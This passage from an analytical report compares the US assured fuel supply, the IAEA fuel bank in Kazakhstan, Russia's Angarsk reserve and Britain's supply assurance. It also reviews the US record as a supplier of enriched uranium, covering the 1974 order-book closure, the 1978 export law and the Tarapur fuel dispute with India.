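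The choice of fabricator also affects the route. If Westinghouse makes the fuel in Columbia, the uranium can stay there until it leaves as finished assemblies. If the fabricator is abroad, the company must ship the hexafluoride to that plant, and its application must identify any intermediate recipient and country. Another government may then have to approve the uranium's arrival and the fuel's departure.

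### The one application

The department has received one application to the reserve, which the applicant withdrew before officials acted on it. The application must have arrived between January 2021, when the department reported that it had received none, and May 2024.

The department called the application "untimely" and the unique issues it raised "unripe", a legal term for a dispute in which the expected harm has not yet happened. The applicant may therefore have asked for uranium before it had lost its supply. The timing fits, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made many utilities worry about Russian deliveries that were still arriving. But this is only a guess, because the department has not named the applicant or described the issues. A garbled sentence in the 2024 paperwork seems to mean that staff spent about 30 hours on the application, more than they had expected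 a complete review to take.

If the guess is right, the case shows that a utility that applies before a delivery fails may not yet qualify, while one that waits may not have enough time for the American decisions and the fabrication. The notice provides no way to reserve uranium in advance or obtain provisional approval. The department could reduce this problem without giving up any uranium by deciding in advance whether a country's credentials were good enough and what evidence of a disruption it would accept.

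There is no public sign of a request after May 2024. This is weak evidence that nobody has made one, because the department protects applicants' confidential business information and does not intend to publish what it collects.

Official forecasts are also a poor guide to demand. The Department of Energy once expected at most one applicant a year, while the NNSA assumed ten in its 2024 notice. The higher number may reflect federal paperwork rules, which generally apply when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people, more than any change in the market. In its 2024 paperwork, the NNSA reported that the reserve was "of great interest" at two nuclear industry events, although nobody there commented on the application.

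The Department of Energy must keep renewing its permission to use the application for the uranium, even if nobody applies. Without that permission, it could not accept a request. The current approval expires on 31 August 2027, according to a third-party listing of the application.

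## Who owns the fuel and who decides on its release

American officials control every stage of a release from the AAFS, from the first review of the application to the export licence. Three other arrangements give the IAEA some control over supply. The agency owns a bank of LEU in Kazakhstan. Russia owns a reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, but has agreed to deliver uranium from it when the head of the IAEA asks. Britain designed a scheme with no stock, in which a government promises not to interrupt an enrichment contract that a customer has already signed.

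The IAEA publishes the conditions for drawing on its fuel bank, and Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016) contains the agreement with the host country. Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) reprints the Angarsk agreement beside a study of it by Anton Khlopkov, a Russian nuclear policy researcher. The British proposal and its model agreement are in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011).

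| | AAFS | IAEA LEU Bank | Angarsk reserve | British assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | US Department of Energy | IAEA | Russia, until delivery | No reserve stock |
| Location | Columbia, South Carolina | Ulba Metallurgical Plant, Kazakhstan | International Uranium Enrichment Center, Angarsk | The supplier's own plants |
| Quantity | About 230 tonnes | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes | Whatever the supply contract covers |
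| Funding | Surplus HEU; contractors took part of the LEU as payment | About $150 million from donors; Kazakhstan pays for storage | Russia | Little or no cost |
| Eligibility | "Good nonproliferation credentials" and an American supplier | Comprehensive safeguards agreement, no diversion found, no open safeguards issue | Same IAEA findings; states without nuclear weapons need safeguards on all peaceful nuclear work | Same IAEA findings, comprehensive safeguards and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
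| Trigger | Disruption that the market cannot address | Exceptional disruption and no other source of LEU | Disruption without a technical or commercial cause | None; the promise applies from the start |
| Decision-maker | Energy Secretary, with the State Department's agreement | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General; Russia must then deliver | Supplier government; the Director General confirms eligibility |
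| Price | Market price at delivery | Full cost of restocking | Average spot price | Contract price |
| Transport | Buyer collects in Columbia | By rail, then through a neighbouring country | Angarsk to St Petersburg, then by sea | Under the supply contract |
| Use so far | None by May 2024; one application, withdrawn | Stock still full in January 2026 | No confirmed release | No confirmed use |
| Main source | Department of Energy | IAEA; Republic of Kazakhstan | Yudin | IAEA |

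The AAFS is bigger than the other two stocks combined. The IAEA estimates that its own 90 tonnes would be enough for one full core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or three reloads. But the Americans assume 38 tonnes per reload, and at that rate it would cover a little over two.

The size of the Angarsk reserve is less certain. Khlopkov describes it as 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which is only about two-thirds uranium by weight. If he is right, the reserve contains about 81 tonnes of uranium, or two American-sized reloads. If the 120 tonnes refers to uranium alone, the reserve contains three reloads. Russia promised 4.95% enrichment for only a third of the stock. The rest may be enriched to as little as 2%, which suits parts of a new reactor's first core better than an ordinary refuelling.

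### How the IAEA came to own uranium

The IAEA's bank began with an offer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. In September 2006 the NTI promised $50 million, given by the investor Warren Buffett, if the IAEA approved a fuel bank and member states added $100 million in money or uranium within two years. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, could not agree, and the NTI had to extend its deadline three times before the Board approved the bank in December 2010.

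The United States gave the nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan $49.54 million, the sum Congress had approved in the 2008 budget. Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*, a 2026 article in an Emirati newspaper, puts the European Union's share at about $32 million. The United Arab Emirates and Kuwait gave $10 million each, Norway $5 million and Kazakhstan $400,000. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that the donations cover the bank's estimated costs for 20 years.

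The United States paid for about a third of a reserve that it does not control. Donors have no say under the conditions for a release, although the United States, like any other member, can raise a safeguards concern when it sits on the Board.

The agency still had to find a host and buy the uranium. It signed the agreement with Kazakhstan in August 2015 and opened the storage facility two years later. The French company Orano supplied the first 32 cylinders in October 2019, and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, supplied the rest that December. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*, this was the agency's largest purchase since it was founded in 1957. The bank took 13 years from offer to full stock. Russia, which already had the uranium and the site, proposed its reserve in June 2007 and finished filling it in November 2010.

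### A release from the IAEA bank

The hypothetical utility in the previous section had six months to replace 38 tonnes of LEU. To use the IAEA bank, it would need its own government to apply, because only member states can, but it would not need an American company. Under a test about as strict as the American one, the Director General would decide whether exceptional circumstances had disrupted the supply and whether the government had been unable to find LEU on the market, from another state or by any other means.

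The Director General would also have to confirm that the agency concluded in its latest annual safeguards report that the country has not diverted declared nuclear material, and that the Board is not considering any safeguards issue about the country. The Board does not vote on the release itself. Khlopkov explains that Angarsk has the same rule because the Board may include governments that stopped the supply for political reasons and would want to block the replacement.

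Those governments could still interfere. An issue disqualifies the customer while the Board is considering it, even if the Board later finds nothing wrong, so a hostile member could try to put one on the agenda. The rule excludes Iran, whose nuclear record has been before the Board for much of the time since 2003. It might also affect Ukraine, because in March 2022 the Board passed a resolution on what Russia's invasion meant for nuclear safety, security and safeguards there. On a literal reading, a country could lose access to the bank because an invader had disrupted inspections on its territory. The Director General would probably apply the rule only to the country's own conduct, but the published wording is unclear on this.

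If the request were approved, the government would sign a supply agreement and pay before the Ulba plant prepared the uranium. Modern Power Systems reported that the plan in 2010 was to charge the prevailing market price. The IAEA now asks for the full cost of restocking, which presumably includes shipping and handling. Replacing one reload during a shortage could cost far more than $100 million. This rule keeps the bank full, but a poor country might struggle to raise the money in time.

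A customer of the bank may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it to another country unless the IAEA agrees. The United States attaches similar conditions to its own uranium, but the customer needs permission from the US government instead.

Kazakhstan must then allow the uranium to leave the country. The host agreement bars it from seizing the IAEA's property or applying export bans to that property. The IAEA must list what it will export at least 90 days ahead, and name the means of transport and the border crossing at least 30 days ahead. If a utility has six months to obtain fuel, the 90-day notice takes up half of that time, so the agency should send the list as soon as it receives a serious request, without waiting for payment.

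The IAEA can avoid two problems by remaining the owner of the uranium until it is outside Kazakhstan. The exemption from export bans covers the IAEA's property, so the uranium might lose that exemption if the agency transferred ownership to the customer at the plant gate. The transfer would apparently also need the Kazakh government's consent, which another clause requires for any sale or transfer of such property inside the country.

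Kazakhstan also has some practical power over the uranium, because its regulators license the company that runs the storage site and oversee safety and security there. If officials used those powers to delay a shipment, the IAEA could take the dispute to three arbitrators. But the agreement allows six months for a party to choose its arbitrator and another six for the first two arbitrators to agree on a third. If both steps took that long, the utility would run out of fuel before the hearing began.

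The last obstacle is that Kazakhstan has no access to the open sea, so a neighbour can still stop a shipment that Kazakhstan has approved. The IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia in June 2015 and with China in April 2017. The first delivery from France went by truck to a port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan, and took more than four weeks. Marta Ferrari, who was managing the project, said the journey had given the agency confidence in using the route for a release.

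If the IAEA gave its 90 days' notice only after approving the request, the notice period and a similar journey would together take about four months, leaving two months for the Director General's decision, the payment and the search for a fabricator.

### A release from Angarsk

The Director General also decides on releases from Angarsk, but the evidence required is different. A customer must show that the disruption has no technical or commercial cause. Prima facie evidence is enough, and the claim stands unless there is clear information against it. Khlopkov's account of the criteria does not include the bank's requirement to try every other source first. A country that one supplier had cut off for political reasons might therefore qualify at Angarsk before it could qualify for the bank or the AAFS.

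Once the customer has signed an agreement with the IAEA, the Director General notifies the Russian government. Russia has no right to judge the customer for itself. It must send the uranium across the country to St Petersburg and arrange all transport and export licences. The IAEA becomes the owner at the port and immediately passes the uranium to the customer. Payment is due by wire transfer the same day, at a price averaged from published spot prices.

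The IAEA insisted on taking over the uranium at the port because it did not want to be liable for an accident on the way there. Russia therefore owns the uranium while it is stored at Angarsk, and the IAEA would have to ask Russia to give it up, carry it to the coast and license its export. In Kazakhstan, the IAEA already owns the uranium and would ask the host country for permission to remove it.

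If Russia refuses, the agreement provides only for consultations. Either side can also end it for any reason on a year's notice. Kazakhstan has less freedom to withdraw because its agreement runs for ten years at a time, and Kazakhstan can leave early only if the IAEA consents or has seriously broken the terms.

Angarsk still has two advantages over the AAFS. First, its customers can read the eligibility rules beforehand, and an international official applies them. Second, the store is under IAEA safeguards, which Russia pays for, and the IAEA first inspected it in December 2010. The NNSA did not offer the same arrangement for the LEU in South Carolina.

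Neither Russia nor the IAEA asks customers to give up enrichment, a condition the United States set in 2005. Even so, the Angarsk plan divided the IAEA Board, which approved it in November 2009 with eight votes against and three abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*.

### Britain's promise not to interrupt supply

The British Nuclear Fuel Assurance is meant to keep a government from stopping deliveries, whereas a reserve helps after they have stopped. The supplier's government, the customer's government and the IAEA sign an agreement tied to one supply contract. The supplier's government then issues the export licence and promises not to suspend or revoke it unless its international obligations or published licensing standards require it to.

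The British scheme avoids one of the worst delays in the American process. A foreign utility that needs AAFS uranium may have to wait for an export licence after it has lost its fuel supply. British officials decide whether to allow the export before any disruption occurs. Other supplier governments can use the same model at almost no cost.

But the supplier's government makes this promise only "so far as it is able". The model agreement does not fix the licensing standards at the date of signature, so a government could apparently publish stricter ones and suspend the licence under them. The government must also suspend the licence whenever the Director General cannot confirm that the customer still meets the safeguards conditions, and it may then ask for the return of uranium already delivered.

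The agreement lasts at most three years, enough for two refuellings at 18-month intervals. The IAEA confirms that the customer is eligible but is not obliged to find uranium if deliveries stop. Despite these limits, the supplier's government gives up some freedom in advance, which the Department of Energy did not do when it opened the AAFS.

### Three ways to lose a supply

How useful each arrangement is depends on who stopped the fuel and why. The table assumes that the customer has a clean safeguards record.

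| | An enrichment company fails commercially | One supplier cuts the customer off for political reasons | The state that owns, hosts or backs the arrangement cuts the customer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAFS | Yes, if nobody else can deliver | Probably, if Washington supports the customer | No |
| IAEA LEU Bank | Only in exceptional circumstances | Yes, if the customer can find no other source | The IAEA has the right to remove the uranium, but Kazakhstan could delay it |
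| Angarsk reserve | No | Yes, if the supplier is not Russian | Russia must deliver, but nobody can make it do so |
| British assurance | No | Only if that supplier's government signed | Partly; this is its purpose |

The AAFS has the broadest terms for a commercial failure, because the test in the 2011 notice is whether the market can solve the problem, whatever caused it. Russia excluded commercial and technical failures from Angarsk. This keeps the reserve from competing with ordinary sellers, but it also means the reserve does not cover a supplier's bankruptcy or a plant breakdown. Under the British scheme, a customer whose supplier failed to enrich the uranium would have a valid export licence but no enriched uranium to import.

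All the reserves were designed for a political cut-off by one supplier, but such a cut-off might not lead to their release. If Russia stopped deliveries to a utility, companies in Europe, China or the United States might still sell to it, perhaps at a higher price. When Russia filled its reserve, Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, argued in World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* that competition made a complete denial of supply very unlikely and that the reserve would probably never be used. He still thought it might reassure countries with no supplies of their own.

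The legal differences become important when the reserve's owner is the one cutting off supply. A utility that has lost American fuel because of a dispute with Washington gets nothing from the AAFS, since the State Department can withhold its agreement. Russia would have to break a commitment to the IAEA to refuse, which might hurt its reputation somewhat, but it could still keep the uranium, which is stored in Siberia.

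Kazakhstan is easier to trust. It mines a great deal of uranium but has no enrichment plant, so it is unlikely to be the country that cut off a customer's LEU in the first place. But the bank's two transit agreements are with Russia and China, which both sell enriched uranium. Although the bank's owner and host have little reason to withhold fuel, a customer in a dispute with Russia might still depend on Russian railways or on China's willingness to help.

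### The war in Ukraine and the routes out

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made that last case much less hypothetical. At the end of 2010, a Ukrainian state company held 10% of the enrichment centre that stores the Angarsk reserve. Khlopkov expected the centre to find regular business in Ukraine, which had 15 working reactors. As an IAEA member, Ukraine could in principle also request uranium from the reserve. But Russia would have to license the export to a country it was attacking, so no Ukrainian utility could sensibly rely on getting the uranium.

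Other countries have less extreme reasons to doubt Angarsk. In November 2024, after the United States banned imports of Russian uranium, Russia restricted exports of enriched uranium to the United States, with exceptions by licence. Financial sanctions could delay the wire transfer, which has to reach Russia on the day of delivery, and a shipowner or insurer might refuse a cargo from St Petersburg. The reserve could still serve a country on good terms with Moscow whose Western supplier had cut it off, but it is now an unsuitable backup for a country that is trying to stop buying Russian fuel.

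The IAEA bank's stock has remained intact through the war. In January 2026, *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Vologodskaya, 2026) reported that the bank held its full 90 tonnes in 60 cylinders. European specialists had tested 24 of the cylinders in 2023 and the other 36 in 2024. They used ultrasound to check the steel without moving the uranium, whereas the usual method is to take each cylinder away, empty it, test it with water under pressure and refill it.

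Getting the uranium out is more doubtful. The IAEA's arrangement for the western route is with TENEX, a subsidiary of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. Azernews' *IAEA, Russia sign agreement on uranium transportation to Kazakhstan* (2018) dates it to 17 September 2018. Rosatom says it covers transport through Russia to and from the bank. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosatom's chief executive and other senior managers, but not the corporation itself. If Western governments imposed broader sanctions, the IAEA might need an exemption before it could pay TENEX to move a shipment, which would further delay delivery to the customer.

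The agreement with China allows shipments to avoid Russia, but fuel for a European utility would take a long detour and depend on China. Kazatomprom also sends some of its natural uranium west across the Caspian Sea, through Azerbaijan and Georgia. The IAEA could try to send LEU by the same route. It would need the consent of both countries, and ships and ports that could handle the cylinders, and would be wise to arrange these before anyone asked for fuel.

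The host agreement entered into force on 31 January 2017 and renews automatically for another ten years unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends. The deadline for stopping the first renewal was therefore the end of January 2026. Relations seem good, since in May the two sides signed a plan for cooperation from 2026 to 2036, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan showcases nuclear energy achievements at IAEA Conference* (2026). That plan covers nuclear power and safety more broadly, so it is only indirect evidence about the bank.

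Because of Kazakhstan's reputation as a custodian, RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* named it in 2026 as a possible storage site for Iran's enriched uranium. That uranium includes about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to an IAEA estimate reported in Al Bayan. The bank could not take this material under its present host agreement, which limits it to uranium enriched to no more than 4.95% and to 60 cylinders, all of which it already has.

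Kazakhstan hosts the international fuel bank but does not intend to depend on it, and is also planning its own uranium reserve for domestic use only. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026) quotes the head of the country's atomic energy agency, who wants to set aside deposits and mined uranium, keep fuel assemblies at each plant and perhaps stockpile LEU.

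### National or international custody

The best argument for a national reserve is that a government can create one from materials and facilities it already has. The United States had surplus HEU and a fuel plant with room for the product. Russia had enriched uranium and an enrichment complex, and Khlopkov reports that Russia spent only about $1 million preparing the storage site. The IAEA, by contrast, had to raise the money, negotiate with a host state and two transit states, and buy all of its uranium.

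Both governments spent little cash on their reserves, but they gave up the income they could have earned by selling the uranium. The LEU in the AAFS was worth about $600 million at the NNSA's 2006 valuation, and the Angarsk uranium was worth about $300 million in early 2011.

A national owner could also deliver faster if it wanted to. The American uranium is at a plant that makes reactor fuel, and it can leave from American ports without a transit state's approval. The Energy Secretary could release it without waiting for an international body to assess the customer's safeguards record. These advantages are real for a close ally that has lost its fuel for reasons unconnected with Washington. They are less certain for other customers, because the officials who could speed up a request could also delay it.

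John Ritch, who led the World Nuclear Association, found a similar flaw in the Russian reserve, even with the IAEA making the decisions. The plan was designed for a case in which governments blocked fuel for a country that had kept its commitments. In World Nuclear News' *Go-ahead for nuclear fuel reserve*, he objected that it "then turns to the same governments to supply the fuel through the IAEA". His criticism applies more strongly to the AAFS, where the supplier government also chooses the customers.

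Most of this objection does not apply to the IAEA bank. The IAEA has no fuel business to protect and no foreign policy to pursue with the uranium, and a customer can check the eligibility rules years before it needs the fuel. However, the reserve is smaller, the customer has to pay a large bill in advance, and the fuel has to travel through countries with their own interests.

A government can use more than one of these arrangements. If it buys its enrichment from Russia, the AAFS is a reasonable backup, because Washington would probably want to help. If it buys from the United States and fears an American cut-off, Angarsk or the IAEA bank would protect it better. A country that distrusts both Washington and Moscow has only the IAEA bank, and it should find out whether China would let the uranium cross its territory before forgoing its own enrichment.

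## Whether recipients had reason to trust a supplier's promise

A country that decides not to build an enrichment plant makes its concession immediately, but the supplier does not have to deliver fuel until years later. By then a different government may be in office, or keeping the promise may go against the interests of the government that sincerely made it. Economists call this a problem of credible commitment. A careful customer therefore considers what the supplier would lose by refusing.

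A supplier can make its promise more credible by raising, in advance, what it would lose by breaking it. It can pay for a stock that someone else controls, as the donors to the IAEA bank did, or grant an export licence before any dispute arises, as in the British scheme. A large order book also helps, because refusing one customer alarms the others. The surest method is to deliver early, because a customer that already has the fuel in its own store no longer depends on the promise.

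How much doubt a customer can accept depends on what the alternatives cost. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor runs 90% of the time and replacement electricity costs $50 a megawatt-hour. Losing a year's output would then cost about $390 million. The reactor needs roughly 156,000 SWU a year. If a small national plant cost $100 per SWU more than the world market, enriching at home would add about $16 million a year, which would be worth paying if the yearly chance of losing a year's output was above about 4%. A spare reload priced at $100 million would cost less, about $5 million a year at 5% interest, and would cover 18 months. These prices are only illustrative, but they suggest that a government worried only about fuel should stockpile it before building centrifuges, provided its supplier will sell it the extra fuel.

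Foreign governments could judge the American offer of 2004 by the country's record as a supplier. The United States had been supplying reactor fuel abroad since the 1950s, and in the 1970s it changed the terms on its customers more than once.

### The closing of the order book in 1974

In the early 1970s the United States was the only country that sold enrichment abroad on a large scale. It sold through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a government agency that owned the country's three enrichment plants. In its agreements with other governments, the United States promised "equitable access", and officials had told Congress and the customers that this meant first come, first served, for Americans and foreigners alike. GAO reviewed the policy for Congress in 1975 and recorded that one reason for it was that favouring some customers would weaken the assurance that the United States was a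 dependable supplier.

In 1973 the AEC began to demand much longer commitments. Customers had to sign eight years before their first delivery, instead of about one, and buy for at least ten years. Those who needed their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. European utilities showed little interest at first. At the end of May the AEC's Brussels office expected them to ask for fuel for seven reactors, but by the deadline they had asked for 33 contracts. GAO thought the oil crisis had sped up their nuclear programmes and that they had begun to doubt whether Europe's own enrichment plants would be ready on time.

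The AEC calculated that its plants could supply reactors with a total capacity of 320,000 megawatts, but signed contracts and pending requests came to 364,000. On 9 June it stopped signing contracts, except for four with Egypt, Israel and Iran that President Nixon had promised during his Middle East diplomacy.

The AEC then had to decide who would get the remaining capacity. Filling requests in the order they arrived would have given most of it to Japan, which had applied early. A group of senior officials from several agencies recommended doing so anyway. After further talks with the State Department, the AEC moved six contracts from Japan to France, West Germany, Spain and Puerto Rico. The table is based on GAO's figures.

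| Customers | Requests pending | Firm contracts by order of arrival | Firm contracts after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, including Puerto Rico | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Japan | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Western Europe | 33 | 1 | 6 |
| Other countries | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 93 | 46 | 48 |

Every American applicant got a firm contract, but 45 foreign applicants got conditional ones that would take effect only if regulators approved the recycling of plutonium as reactor fuel. On 6 August Nixon assured these customers that they would get their fuel from American sources in any event. He resigned three days later. Officials repeated the assurance but could not say where the enrichment would come from. They hoped that private companies would build new plants, and they mentioned a government stockpile of enriched uranium that could cover the gap for a while. The United States later turned against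 reprocessing, which plutonium recycling depends on, and so no longer wanted the contracts' condition to be met.

Mexico was buying two American reactors through the IAEA, and the United States had signed supply agreements with Mexico and the agency in February and June 1974. The agreements stated that the IAEA guaranteed nothing. Even so, the AEC gave Mexico two firm contracts because of them, although Mexico's place in the queue would have earned it only conditional ones. This small case suggests that a promise was harder to disregard when it was made in an agreement that included an international body.

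The shortage resulted partly from government policy. According to a White House paper in the Ford Library, from 1971 the government had wanted private industry to build the next enrichment plants. The AEC stopped taking orders before any company had committed to building one. One group was studying a plant that would cost about $3 billion, but two of its three members had withdrawn. A new plant took about eight years to build.

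No reactor lost a delivery in 1974, since the fuel in question was not due for at least four years. But the utilities affected had to plan reactors without knowing who would fuel them. *Staff Meetings with Euratom and DOE Representatives* (Shea, 1979), a report to the NRC, includes a letter describing the case of Badenwerk, a West German utility. Badenwerk had a 1971 contract covering its planned Philippsburg 2 reactor. When it enlarged the design from 864 to 1,253 megawatts and asked for more fuel, the AEC had no capacity left to sell.

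According to GAO, two European enrichment consortia, the French-led Eurodif and the British, Dutch and German Urenco, were already firming up their plans in March 1974, before the closure. Some European utilities had been avoiding long American contracts so that they could buy from these two. The closure then removed the consortia's main competitor from the market for new long-term contracts. GAO warned in 1975 that this might encourage foreign suppliers and that the United States might lose its influence over other countries' nuclear policies.

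### The export conditions of 1978

In May 1974, while the AEC was still taking orders, India set off a nuclear explosion. It had made the plutonium in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. In the hearings published as the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), John Glenn, the main Senate sponsor of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, called the test a prime motivation for the law. The House passed the bill 411 to 0 and the Senate passed it 88 to 3.

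The Act allowed nuclear exports to a country without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA could inspect all of that country's peaceful nuclear activities, including those that used no American supplies, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. The requirement took effect after a grace period of up to two years, and it covered fuel that the United States had already agreed to sell. Bickwit (1980) recalled in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act* that Joseph Nye, a State Department official, had complained to Congress about an "18-month guillotine". The president could waive the requirement, but Congress could overrule him.

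The same law also made reliable supply to cooperative countries a national policy. In it, the U.S. Congress told the president to begin talks on international arrangements for meeting the world's fuel needs and to propose a stockpile of LEU large enough to generate up to 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, more than ten times what the AAFS could support. Countries without nuclear weapons would benefit from the wider scheme only if they accepted full-scope safeguards and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under their own control. Bush's 2004 offer was therefore close to one Congress had outlined 26 years earlier, and the United States seems never to have built the earlier stockpile.

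According to Shea, Jan Mennicken, head of the European Community's nuclear supply agency, told NRC staff in March 1979 that trouble with American export licences had disrupted factory schedules, raised costs and caused layoffs, though it had not yet seriously endangered any reactor. Europeans had expected the new law to make licensing smoother, but American officials had asked for further information, such as written assurances about physical security.

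The quarrel extended to the metal tubes that hold the fuel. American officials asked for talks about spent fuel at an Argentine reactor because a West German company had made the fuel assemblies with American tubes, although the uranium came from elsewhere. The Germans threatened to buy their tubes from another country, and the Americans dropped the request.

In February 1979 the West German utility Badenwerk cancelled its American enrichment contract for Philippsburg 2, worth about $75 million. Its representatives said in Washington that they were very pleased with the quality, delivery, terms and price, but objected to the export licence, which passed through the State, Defense and Commerce departments, the arms control agency and the NRC, any of which could hold up the fuel. Badenwerk regarded political changes to export licensing as equivalent to a breach of contract and was willing to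 pay more elsewhere. It had already arranged to buy from Urenco and the Soviet Union. The licensing system had damaged the American offer so badly that Badenwerk would buy from Moscow during the Cold War, partly for security of supply.

In a letter to the NRC that May, the Department of Energy (1979) called such cancellations "a trend in the wrong direction". The department had just resumed taking orders after five years. It was also losing contracts for operating reactors, whose owners still needed fuel every year but were moving to European suppliers.

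The commercial damage is harder to attribute to the law. Department figures attached to Shea's report list five foreign contracts lost between June 1978 and February 1979, worth about $580 million, and eight more at risk, worth about $1 billion. The remaining foreign contracts were worth about $13 billion. Four of the five lost contracts were for reactors that their owners had cancelled or delayed. Representatives of the European Community said the main reason for the cancellations was a wish to use spare capacity at Europe's own plants. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy*, published in 1980, found little evidence that the Act had caused lost export sales.

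These explanations are more compatible than they seem. When other suppliers have spare capacity, a customer pays little or nothing extra to switch, so even a slight doubt about licences can be enough to make it leave. In 1974 the same doubt would not have made customers leave, because there were almost no other suppliers they could turn to.

Outright refusals were rare. By March 1979 the NRC had considered more than a hundred major export applications under the new law and had sent the president only one that it could not approve. Buyers worried about delay and about what Congress might do next. The Department of Energy proposed an export licence that would always run five years ahead, matching the period for which customers had to commit themselves. This would have addressed the utilities' complaint without weakening the conditions on inspection.

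There was a good reason for the conditions. If a supplier promises fuel whatever the customer does, the customer can use the nuclear trade to prepare for a bomb without losing its supply. Most buyers of American fuel already accepted inspection of all their nuclear work, so the central requirement of the Act changed little for them. They did have a fair grievance over timing, because Washington changed the terms after they had signed contracts and built reactors that depended on them. Buyers whose conduct nobody had questioned also had to complete the extra paperwork.

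### Fuel for Tarapur

India's agreement with the United States was much more specific than a general promise of access. IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) reprints it. In 1963 the United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium it needed for the two American reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, under an agreement that was to run until 1993. India agreed to use no other enriched uranium there and to hold only enough for a full load, plus whatever extra both governments thought necessary for continuous operation.

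India therefore could neither sign a contract with a second seller nor build up a large stock, the usual protections against an unreliable supplier. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* describes talks in October 1980 in which an Indian official, Eric Gonsalves, complained that Washington was limiting India to one year's supply, while West Germany and Japan had enough in stock for seven or eight years.

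The 1978 Act made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, and India refused them. India already accepted inspections at Tarapur, but most of its other facilities were closed to the IAEA. *U.S.-India safeguards dispute* reports that India wanted the superpowers to accept full-scope safeguards themselves, ban nuclear tests and make significant moves towards disarmament. Only one of India's 15 major nuclear facilities, Tarapur, had come from the United States. A threat to stop the fuel could hurt that plant but gave Washington little influence over the rest of the programme.

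American senators had strong grounds for wanting to stop the supply of fuel to India. India had used American heavy water to make plutonium for a nuclear explosion, although the United States had told it in 1970 that American materials were not for that purpose. India called the test peaceful and would not rule out another. Senator Abraham Ribicoff argued that if India got its fuel anyway, other countries would have the right to ask for exemptions too. The administration told the same hearings that, as far as it knew, India had kept its obligations under the 1963 agreement, so the dispute was about what India had done outside that agreement.

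President Carter overruled the NRC in April 1978 and ordered the sale of about eight tonnes of uranium, according to ThePrint. A House vote to block the sale failed by 227 to 181. Two more applications, for about 19 tonnes each, were pending when the grace period ended in March 1980. The administration argued that they were exempt from the new requirement because the fuel was meant to leave before the deadline. Bickwit, the NRC's top lawyer, found this argument "not defensible", and in May the NRC again declined to approve the exports. Carter authorised them in June.

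His administration gave several reasons. It wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it feared that Moscow would replace the United States as Tarapur's supplier. India had also said it would keep its side of the 1963 agreement only while the fuel kept coming. Tarapur's spent fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, which India might feel free to extract if the agreement collapsed. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified against the sale, called the plutonium "a kind of hostage".

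Rowen meant this as a reason to stop, but it also helps explain why the United States kept supplying a customer that had failed a U.S. legal test. If Washington had refused, it would have lost its veto over the plutonium. A utility that buys a single reload from the AAFS would have no comparable leverage over the Energy Secretary.

Congress only narrowly let the 1980 shipments go ahead, after Secretary of State Edmund Muskie had assured a senator that the second would wait until India needed it. In the October talks, Gonsalves said that an indefinite delay could amount to default. Thomas Pickering of the State Department denied this and said the second shipment would go when India's fuel factory needed it, unless India set off another nuclear explosion. Gonsalves wondered aloud whether the two countries would be better off ending their nuclear relationship.

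People in western India may have had less electricity because of the dispute. Muskie (1980) reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* that India's foreign minister had told him past delays had kept Tarapur below full capacity. Before the Act passed, an ambassador had warned that delaying a licence could lead to expensive air freight and blackouts in Gujarat, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Both men were pressing for fuel, so their claims need some caution.

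Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement. An Indian editorial, the Girilal Jain Archive's *Breach of an agreement*, argued that the United States had in effect abrogated it by making supply depend on a condition that was not in the original deal. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* argued that India was already in breach because it claimed it could use the plutonium for any purpose after 1993, and that this breach entitled the United States to suspend deliveries. India has the better argument about the fuel, because the 1963 agreement does not require full-scope safeguards, but its claim about the plutonium is much more doubtful.

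The United States and India eventually found another seller. Jayita Sarkar, a historian, argues in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* that by late 1979 Washington had settled on France as a supplier that was neither American nor Soviet. India's foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha (1982) that the United States had formally proposed this in July 1982. The two governments amended their agreement that November, and France supplied the plant for the rest of the original term. *France stops supply of uranium* (Down To Earth, July 1993) reported that France would not continue when the arrangement ended in October.

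Tarapur thus had a supplier for roughly the 30 years India had bargained for, but for the last decade or so that supplier was not the United States, which had made the promise. The case is extreme, since few AAFS customers are likely to test a nuclear device. But the 1963 agreement committed the United States to far more than the AAFS notice does. It named the plant, covered all its needs and ran for three decades, and a later Congress still changed the terms.

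### Objections to the offers made after 2004

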